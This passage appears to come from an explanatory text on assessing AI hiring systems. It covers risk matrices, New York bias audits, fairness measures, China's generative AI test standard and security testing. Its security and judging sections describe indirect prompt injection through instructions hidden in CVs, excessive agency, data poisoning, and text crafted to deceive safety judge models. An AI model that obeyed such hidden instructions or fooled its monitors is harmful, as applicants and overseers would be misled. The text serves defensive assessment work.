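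The impact scale defines financial losses in pounds. A loss to the organisation of between £50,000 and £200,000 scores 3, and a loss of between £200,000 and £1 million scores 4. It describes effects on equity and fairness only with adjectives, from a "slight negative impact" through "noticeable" and "significant" to "severe". The team therefore has to decide whether marking down every applicant with a career break is noticeable (3) or significant (4).

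Even for financial losses, where the figures are clear, the scores can rank risks in the wrong order. A 49% chance of losing £190,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9, while a 21% chance of losing £210,000 scores 3 × 4 = 12. But the first risk has the higher expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss), at £93,100 compared with £44,100 for the second.

The risk analyst Tony Cox described this problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). It is easiest to see on a four-cell grid, where probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. Suppose a risk is low if both values are below 0.5, medium if only one is above it, and high if both are. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.01 is then medium, while a risk with 0.49 on both axes is low. The expected losses are 0.0051 and 0.2401, so the "low" risk is about 47 times as large as the "medium" one.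 A finer grid reduces such errors but cannot remove them, because every cell still covers a range of values.

Matrices perform worst when more likely risks tend to be less severe. This may well be the case in hiring, where serious wrongs are much rarer than minor slights. Suppose each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. Every medium risk then has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is less than 0.125. Every low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is more than 0.125. A team that dealt with all the medium risks first would therefore do worse than a team that chose risks at random.

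Defenders of the matrix usually argue that it serves to organise a discussion and that nobody should read its scores as measurements. A team with no data on wrongful rejections still needs a way to begin its assessment. To place a hazard on the grid, people must state separately how likely and how bad they think it is. A recruiter who believes that the software rarely misreads a CV may then learn that the trade union representative has heard of a dozen cases. Cox's comparison also requires a number for severity, and there is no agreed unit for the wrong of a degrading rejection.

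This defence is convincing as long as people can still dispute the order. The UK toolkit mostly allows this. It is a starting point for teams, who should combine expert judgement with past data and experiments when they estimate likelihood. The defence is much weaker when a score triggers a legal duty. A team could then avoid an outside review by arguing that a probability is 19% rather than 21%, the kind of "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about.

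### Residual risk and who accepts it

Once the team has chosen safeguards for a hazard, it rates the hazard again to estimate the residual risk. Suppose it first gave the career-break problem a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 4, for a score of 16. If a recruiter will reread every low-scored CV, the team might reduce the likelihood to 2 and the score to 8. The lower score assumes that recruiters keep doing the rereading, and if they stop, the risk returns to 16 even if the register still shows 8.

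The UK government groups safeguards into four categories: avoiding a risk, limiting it, transferring it to someone else, or accepting it. Transfer makes sense for financial risks, which a department can insure against, but transferring an ethical risk can leave the problem unsolved. One of the toolkit's suggestions for poor accuracy is to warn users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk. This may shift the blame to the recruiter using the system, but it does not help the rejected applicant.

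The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) ranks responses to risk in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The department could avoid the career-break problem by removing employment dates before the model scores a CV, or mitigate it by having recruiters reread low-scored CVs. It could restore applicants' chances by reopening the competition, with financial compensation as the last resort.

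Someone must then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat sets the percentage bands for all departments, so project teams cannot choose a convenient threshold. Under HUDERIA, the authorities or the project team decide. If they conclude that a use is incompatible with respect for human rights, the project should end, however large the benefit.

British departments set a "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to take, and the departmental board should ideally approve it. The toolkit gives example wordings that departments should adapt for five levels, from "averse" to "eager". For fairness, an averse department would not accept any project that may affect people's rights or discriminate unfairly. An eager department would accept a high risk of unfair discrimination where "exceptional benefits could be realised" and it takes appropriate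 steps to reduce the risk.

A board would probably struggle to defend the eager wording to the people who faced the discrimination, and equality law applies whatever risk appetite the board chooses. Taken literally, the averse wording would prevent a department from recruiting at all, because almost any hiring process may affect someone's rights, including one that uses no software.

Under all these arrangements, officials set the threshold for acceptable risk and applicants bear the consequences, which is the moral hazard that Douglas and colleagues describe. A department could reduce the problem by agreeing the threshold with trade unions and disability organisations before anyone knows the scores, and by publishing it. HUDERIA encourages this kind of consultation but does not require it.

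### Adding up unlike harms

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 applicants get their confirmation email a day late, and 4 blind applicants can't use the upload page at all. The team gives each late email 1 point and each exclusion 100 points. The late emails total 900 points and the exclusions 400, so the team fixes the emails first. Averaging makes the exclusions even harder to notice, because they come to only 0.4 points per applicant.

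The team could raise the weight of an exclusion to 1,000 points. This gives the right answer here, but 5,000 late emails would still outweigh the exclusion. Enough small annoyances will outweigh any finite weight the team chooses.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discussed a similar case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician at a television station is trapped and suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss comes close to his. On this view, an assessor should compare the claims of individuals rather than add up small losses, because nobody suffers the total.

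The number of people harmed still seems to matter when the harms are alike. If one fault shuts out 4 applicants and another shuts out 40, and the department can repair only one this week, it should repair the one that shuts out 40. A reasonable compromise is to add up harms of similar seriousness but not let any number of trivial harms outweigh a grave one. It is hard to decide which harms are similar enough to add up. Losing a day's pay is worse than getting an email late and not as bad as losing a job, and a long enough chain of such comparisons can connect trivial harms to grave ones.

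Canada's questionnaire adds up points for very different things. The impact and decision areas together carry 60 points, so a system that scored the maximum in both and nothing elsewhere would get 35.5% and be at Level II. A real system that affected people so badly would probably score points in other areas too, but it would need at least 27 points from matters such as the security classification of its data to reach Level III.

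A total also depends on how the team divides hazards into entries. If it lists "late email", "unclear email" and "email in the wrong language" separately but has only one entry for the upload page, "upload page does not work with screen readers", email problems can add points three times and upload page problems only once. A team that wants a lower or higher total can merge or split entries to get it.

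For a risk with several possible outcomes, the UK toolkit also allows assessors to use the highest impact score instead of a weighted combination. This keeps a grave outcome visible, but it gives a fault that shuts out 4 people the same score as one that shuts out 40. HUDERIA would instead reflect the effect on the blind applicants in its level of exposure, since the fault affects every member of the group.

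The department can report the worst effect on any person, the number of people affected and the share of each group affected side by side, instead of choosing a single number. It can keep security severity scores in a separate column. It can also set limits that apply whatever the total score, such as not launching the system while it completely excludes a group of qualified applicants. Under that limit, the department would have to fix the upload page before launch but could fix the late emails afterwards.

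## Bias audits and content tests with a pass mark

Questionnaires and risk matrices turn people's opinions about a system into numbers. Regulators can also prescribe a test of what the system does, with a formula that anyone with the data can check. New York City tells auditors how to compare the rates at which a hiring tool selects different groups, but it sets no pass mark. China's national standard for generative AI services, such as chatbots, does set pass marks. For example, at least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks.

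### Who needs a bias audit in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

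The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a score does this if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A New York employer would therefore need an audit if it used the department's ranking system and its recruiters worked down the list from the top. Another employer with the same software would not need one if it said that the score counted for no more than work experience.

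The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Several employers can share one audit of the same tool, but an employer that already uses the tool must first give the auditor its own data. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation.

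### Selection rates and impact ratios

If a tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the tool selects 150 men and 105 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

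The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, which can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader categories. In a hypothetical example from the city, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

That last figure comes from just 12 people, and ratios for small groups are very unstable. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish their reason and the group's numbers. This avoids ratios that are mostly noise, but it means the smallest groups get the least scrutiny.

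Even the 0.70 in the first example could be due to chance if the groups were smaller. If the tool selected 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. With 500 people in each group and the same selection rates, it would be about one time in a thousand. The city does not require a particular test of statistical significance.

The department's system ranks applicants, and for scoring tools the auditor uses a different rate, the scoring rate, which is the share of a group's members who score above the median for all applicants. This works well if recruiters invite roughly the top half of the list to interview, but it can miss a large disparity if they invite fewer people. If half of the 500 men and half of the 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if recruiters invite only the top 100 applicants, and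 70 of those are men, then 14% of men and 6% of women get an interview, for a ratio of 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 bias audits the researchers could find up to November 2024 and criticised them, among other things, for using measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

They also criticise the amount of missing data. Suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the tool selects 120 of the men (30%) and 104 of the women (26%), for a ratio of 0.87. Another 200 applicants leave the question blank, and the tool selects 50 of them. If it selected 40 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women in that group, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants would be 0.71. The city does not let auditors guess people's sex or race to fill such gaps, and requires them only to publish how many people they left out.

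Auditors still have a lot of freedom. When an employer has too little data from real applicants, the auditor may use test data, and the city requires only an explanation of where that data came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The choice could matter a great deal for the department, since a recruiter who rereads low-scored CVs might advance some of the women the system marked down. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems in building software for these audits, including unreliable data and the narrow range of groups covered. Local Law 144 requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit would not reveal that blind applicants cannot use the department's upload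 page.

### The four-fifths rule

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. In the example with 500 men and 500 women, the ratio of 0.70 is below 0.8, and the tool would have had to select 120 women instead of 105 to reach the threshold. The four-fifths threshold is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a low ratio may still be acting lawfully if the selection method is job-related and the business needs it, and a high ratio does not rule out discrimination.

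New York City took its calculation from these guidelines but left out the threshold. According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 does not require employers to take any particular action in response to the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws. Illinois has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

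The future of the federal rule is uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

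Employers would still have reasons to calculate the ratio. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Congress wrote that liability into the Civil Rights Act, and a government legal office's opinion does not repeal a statute or bind the courts. State and city laws against discrimination also still apply.

The city's audits also depend on federal rules because Local Law 144 takes its sex and race categories from a federal reporting form, the EEO-1. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and in December its commissioners voted 2-1 to end the data collection, as Hsu reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Auditors could keep using the old categories, but the city may need to write them into its own rules.

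### What employers published

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for the documents the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and the researchers who checked their work found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published a report.

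These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted the report on a page that the students missed. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. Of the 26 employers that answered its follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant workers.

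Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That would be rational for an employer with a bad result, since a low published ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, while the penalty for not publishing starts at a few hundred dollars and depends on somebody noticing. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

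The city was unlikely to notice problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the law's first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called that enforcement "ineffective". City staff had found one problem in 32 cases, and the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% went to the wrong place. This is a serious weakness because enforcement has relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software has scored them.

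The city has promised to improve its enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the responsible agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and advises employers to expect stricter enforcement. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers follow that advice. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also predicts that the agency will become more aggressive, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, but this forecast is about the agency's work as a whole. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

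### Why one fairness measure is not enough

Even an honest audit with complete data would not show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Choosing applicants by lottery, without regard to their CVs, would produce an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample.

To judge a tool's accuracy, the department would need to know how many applicants in each group are capable of the job. This share is the base rate, *p*. It could then calculate three further numbers for each group:

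- the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of invited applicants who are capable
- the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of capable applicants whom the tool rejects
- the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of the other applicants whom the tool invites

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how these are connected in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime:

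FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting applicants. Out of *N* applicants, *pN* are capable, and the tool invites (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each capable person it invites, it also invites (1 − PPV)/PPV people who are not capable. The false positive rate is the number of these mistaken invitations divided by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of applicants who are not capable.

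Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 people are capable. The tool invites 40 of them and 10 others, for a false positive rate of 10/50, or 20%. In group B, only 20 people are capable. The tool invites 16 of them and 4 others, for a false positive rate of 4/80, or 5%. Invited applicants are equally likely to be capable in both groups, and capable applicants have the same chance of an interview, but a weak applicant from group A is four times as likely to get one as a weak applicant from group B.

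The department could change the threshold for group B, but equalising any one number makes another less equal. The table shows the case where the tool still invites 16 of the 20 capable people in group B and the department reaches its aim by inviting more of the other people in that group.

| Group and aim | Invited | PPV | FNR | FPR | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
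| Group B, with the same PPV as A | 20 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.40 |
| Group B, with the same FPR as A | 32 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Group B, meeting the four-fifths rule | 40 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.80 |

A better tool would reduce the conflict. A perfect tool would make no errors in either group, but it would still invite 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so its impact ratio would remain 0.40. If the base rates were equal, all the measures could be equal too.

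The most important measure depends on how errors affect people. In hiring, the worst error for an applicant is usually a false negative, because a capable person loses a chance at a job. When a court uses software to predict reoffending, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. Someone has to choose between these concerns and defend the choice, because it can't be calculated from the formula.

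A good argument for keeping the impact ratio, despite its limits, is that it can be calculated without judging who is capable. The other measures require that judgment, and the department has the information only for people it hired, often as ratings by their managers. If managers underrate people from group B, the measured base rate of 20% is too low, and a tool can look accurate because it repeats the managers' mistake. A low impact ratio gives the department reason to look for a cause, which may be the tool, the way the department advertises jobs or something that happened long before anyone applied.

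### China's question banks and pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025. It mainly concerns generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process by which providers register these services with the authorities. It is formally a recommended standard, and CSET, an American research centre that translated it, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

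The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as violence, pornography, false information and inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health. Five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

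To test a service, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The provider also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank covers subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

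| What the assessor tests | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |
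| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The two refusal tests work well together because a provider could easily pass the first by making its model refuse anything sensitive, but that model would fail the second.

Providers can do all of this themselves, and the standard also offers the method to regulators and outside evaluators. It is separate from the work of China's ethics committees. The standard requires providers to write down how to recognise each of the 31 risks, which should make the judgements more consistent, but it does not specify how many people must read each answer or what happens when they disagree. Its rules are stricter for people who label training data for safety. They must take training and pass an assessment,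 and a second person must review every label.

### How precise a 90% pass rate is

A pass rate measured on a sample of questions only estimates how the model would do on all the similar questions the provider could have asked. For a pass rate *r* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). At a 90% pass rate, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points on all 2,000 questions and about 1.9 points on the minimum sample of 1,000. On the refusal tests, a model that refuses 95% of 300 questions has a margin of about 2.5 points.

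The standard compares the measured rate directly with 90%, so a model whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass about half the time. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass the human check about one time in six. If its provider could run the test five times with fresh questions and report the best result, the model would have about a 60% chance of passing. A regulator could prevent this by requiring providers to report every attempt. It could also require the lower end of the margin of error to be above 90%, which would mean a measured rate of about 92% on 1,000 questions.

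Pass rates are much less precise for a single risk. A pass rate of 90% on the 50 questions about age discrimination would have a margin of error of about 8 points, and a random sample of half the bank would include only about 25 of those questions. The standard also sets no pass mark for individual risks. If a bank of 2,000 has 50 questions each on discrimination by sex, age, health and belief, a model could fail all 200 and still score 90% on the whole bank if it answered everything else acceptably. This is a more serious problem than the sampling error, and a provider could fix it by also reporting results for each risk.

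### Whether the questions measure the right thing

Asking more questions reduces the sampling error but does not correct for a poor choice of questions. The quotas for the 31 risks account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and a provider could use the other 870 for subjects that its model handles well. The same model might score 97% on one question bank and 85% on another, with a small margin of error on each score, even though both banks met the quotas.

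The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and then test it again. If the final test includes questions from that bank, the model may score well only because it has seen them before. Real users also phrase things differently from test writers, and some try to trick the model, which adversarial testing should cover.

The pass mark, like a total risk score, adds together different kinds of harm. An answer that is mildly rude about an occupation counts as one failure, and so does one that encourages terrorism. Assessors could set a separate limit for the most serious failures.

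Some categories are also political choices. A factual account of a protest might count as undermining social stability in China and as an ordinary history lesson elsewhere. Assessors could agree perfectly on how to apply that category and still wrong users by keeping true information from them. A high pass rate shows only that the model conforms to the list of categories, which may not describe real wrongs.

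For the department, the biggest limitation of the Chinese test is that it examines only what a model writes. The ranking system could give unobjectionable reasons for every score and still put women with career breaks at the bottom of the list. A bias audit would probably detect this if enough women were affected. But the audit would not cover the reasons, so it would miss a system that selected men and women equally but told a rejected applicant that mothers tire easily. The department should test both the scores and the text.

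### Language models as judges

Automated judging is attractive because reading 1,000 answers takes people several days, and providers have to repeat the assessment after every important update. The standard's examples of automated methods are keywords and classification models, which assign content to categories. A keyword filter can flag an answer that quotes a slur to explain why it is offensive, and miss a polite argument that women make poor managers. A general language model can take context into account. An assessor gives it the question, the answer and a description of the risks, and asks whether the answer is acceptable.

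*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the model judges tended to favour longer answers, and the order of the answers affected their choices. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own text more highly than people did. A provider that uses its own model as the judge should therefore expect inflated scores.

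Judges have done worse on safety than these general results might suggest. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judge models in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) and found that apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. When Eiras and colleagues changed the style of harmful answers in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), the share that judges missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. When they added text designed to deceive the judge, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe. Newer models may well do better, but an assessor would have to check this for the particular judge, language and risks.

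A judge's mistakes can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose that 85% of a model's answers are acceptable. The judge correctly accepts 98% of these, but it also accepts half of the unacceptable ones. The measured pass rate is 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.908, so the model appears to pass with 91%. Testing 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. The judge would also agree with accurate human graders on 91% of answers, even though it misses half of the failures.

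An assessor who knows both of the judge's acceptance rates can correct the result. The true pass rate is the measured rate minus the share of unacceptable answers that the judge accepts, divided by the difference between the two acceptance rates. Here that is (0.908 − 0.5)/(0.98 − 0.5) = 0.85. The Chinese standard reduces the danger more simply, by also requiring the model to pass a human check. However, people and software may judge different samples, so the assessor may not discover which answers they disagree about.

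To estimate the judge's acceptance rates, people have to grade some of the same answers, including enough unacceptable ones. If 15% of answers are unacceptable, a random sample of 300 contains about 45 of them, and an estimate that the judge misses half would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points. To reduce this to 5 points, people would have to grade about 2,600 answers, more than twice as many as the standard's human check requires. Grading that many could still save work if the provider used the same judge for many later tests, but the provider would need to grade a new sample whenever the judge changed or the model's writing style changed noticeably.

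## Assessing security

A security assessment examines what happens when someone chooses a system's input in order to cheat, steal or disrupt, whereas bias audits and content tests mainly measure how the system handles ordinary input. Attackers can easily reach the department's ranking system, because anyone can upload a CV and the language model reads whatever it contains. The assessor maps the system, lists the threats to it, checks basic controls and then attacks it. The assessor scores each weakness by severity and tests again after the vendor's fixes.

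### Assets, data flows and permissions

The assessor starts with an inventory of everything worth protecting and how the parts connect. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires this inventory. The department's inventory includes the stored CVs, the scores and reasons, the hiring criteria, staff passwords and the system prompt (the standing instructions the vendor gives the model).

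Next, the assessor follows one CV through the system. An applicant uploads a file, a converter extracts the text, and the model reads that text together with the system prompt. It returns a score and reasons, which a database stores and a recruiter sees. The weakest point is where the CV joins the system prompt, because a language model receives both as text and cannot reliably distinguish the department's instructions from any that an applicant writes in the CV.

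The model's permissions limit the damage that a hidden instruction can do. If the model can only score one CV at a time, the instruction can distort one applicant's score and reasons. If the model can also search other CVs, the instruction might reach other people's data, and if it can send email, that data might leave the department. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* uses the term "excessive agency" for a system that can act beyond its intended scope. The ETSI standard allows a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and requires a risk assessment for each permission. Developers must also manage the risks of unused functions, such as a model's ability to read images when the department only accepts text.

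### Listing threats

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. It is best done while the design can still change. The department's attackers might include an applicant who wants an interview, a criminal who wants addresses and work histories, and a recruiter who wants to help a friend. Someone could also flood the upload page just before the deadline.

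Shared taxonomies help the team remember less obvious attacks and describe its findings in terms that other assessors use. Sotiropoulos refers readers to three. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. OWASP, a software security community, publishes an online guide and a top ten list for applications that use language models.

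| Taxonomy | How it sorts attacks | Use in the department's case |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | By the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and the techniques that serve it | Tracing how an uploaded CV could lead step by step to a data breach |
| NIST | By the type of AI, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and access | Classifying the CV attack as *indirect* prompt injection, since the attacker writes material that someone else gives the model |
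| OWASP top ten | By common weaknesses in applications | Checking for prompt injection, which comes first in the 2025 list, and excessive agency, which comes sixth |

The ETSI standard recommends that threat models also cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. This could happen if the vendor retrained the model on the department's shortlists, because the model would learn to treat every manipulated CV that was shortlisted as an example of a good one. The standard lists two further threats, model inversion and membership inference, in which an attacker studies a model's outputs to learn about its training data, for example whether it included a particular person's CV.

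A taxonomy covers known kinds of attack but not how likely each one is. The ETSI standard's categories of people also fit this case badly. "End-users" are employees and consumers who use the system, and "affected entities" are people and technologies that it does *not* directly affect. A rejected applicant does not clearly belong in either group, so the security team should take its list of people from the ethical assessment.

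### Baseline controls and what conformity shows

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has 13 principles, which run from staff training and design to the disposal of old models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI, one of the three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard that December, with much of the wording unchanged. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. The British trade association techUK expected the UK to update its code to match (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026).

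These are some of the ETSI provisions most relevant to the department:

| Provision | Strength | What the assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs | Shall | Whether the converter removes or flags hidden text |
| Test the system before deployment | Shall | The test plan and results |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Should | Who did the tests and who employs them |
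| Log the actions of the system and its users | Shall | Whether the logs show which CV produced which score |
| Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour | Should | Whether anyone investigated a sudden jump in scores |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Should | The date of the last test and the current model version |

The department could therefore have its own staff do the tests, never review its logs, and still meet every requirement in this table. The standard also sets no minimum number of attacks to try and no maximum success rate for them. Conformity shows that an organisation has certain safeguards and procedures, which is useful, but not that its system will resist a manipulated CV.

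Operators may also consider the cost of controls and their own risk tolerance, which creates the same moral hazard as with ethical risks. The standard acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls.

Sotiropoulos's guide leaves the question of how to verify conformity to standards bodies and the certification sector. ETSI covers this in a separate specification. Verification also goes out of date. In announcing a method for continuous, automated assessment, ETSI (2026) stated that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing.

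### Security gaps in three frameworks

Many organisations rely on general AI frameworks for security advice. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviews three of them line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; a toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator; and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers independently recorded any passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. After correcting for chance, their agreement on whether a passage was a problem (not on how serious it was) ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

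The researchers identified 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The most common cause in NIST and ALTAI was a process defined too poorly to follow. The ICO toolkit suggests mapping data flows but does not require it, so a department could follow the toolkit and never find the point where CV text is combined with the system prompt. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns and rejected some, including the concern that nobody could enforce the ICO toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer. The experts thought that keeping records of the consultations would be enough.

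The study's best-known figures are its "compliance-security gaps" of 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. It defines each gap as the percentage of identified concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. The gaps therefore measure how serious the findings were, not what share of real attacks would succeed. They are also inconsistent with the study's own counts, which give about 63%, 61% and 63%, and another passage puts the NIST gap at 56%.

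The study also did not estimate how many problems the researchers missed, and it examined each framework separately, although an organisation may use several together. The researchers acknowledge that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never meant to be security standards. The study's list of vague passages is more useful than its percentages, which are too unreliable to rank the frameworks.

### Testing as an adversary

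The department's red team might write 300 fictional CVs and have the system score each one with and without an added instruction. The team should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as moving an applicant above the cut-off for interviews. It should also score some unchanged CVs several times, because a language model may give the same CV slightly different scores. If scores for an unchanged CV vary by three points, a two-point rise after adding an instruction is weak evidence that the instruction worked.

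Some testers should have only the access and information an applicant has, to show how hard the attack is for an outsider. Others should see the system prompt and the technical documents. They will probably find more weaknesses in the same time, and an attacker who used to work for the vendor might know as much.

The red team should test the whole system. The converter may strip out an instruction that would have manipulated the model, or preserve one that the vendor never tested on the model. Recruiters may notice that a top-ranked CV doesn't match the job, or they may trust the score. If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, the ETSI standard requires it to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. The department could include a few manipulated CVs in a practice shortlist and count how many its recruiters catch.

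Testers also need ordinary CVs to find out how often a filter flags honest applicants. Scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable, and some accessible documents contain hidden descriptions for screen readers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 CVs contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the other 990 would flag about 20 honest applicants. If the department rejected every flagged CV automatically, the filter would harm more people than the attack did, so a recruiter should look at the flagged text first.

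### Why a low success rate can mislead

An attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts is likely to succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts, even though it can look unimportant in a test report. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 attempts at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

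| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
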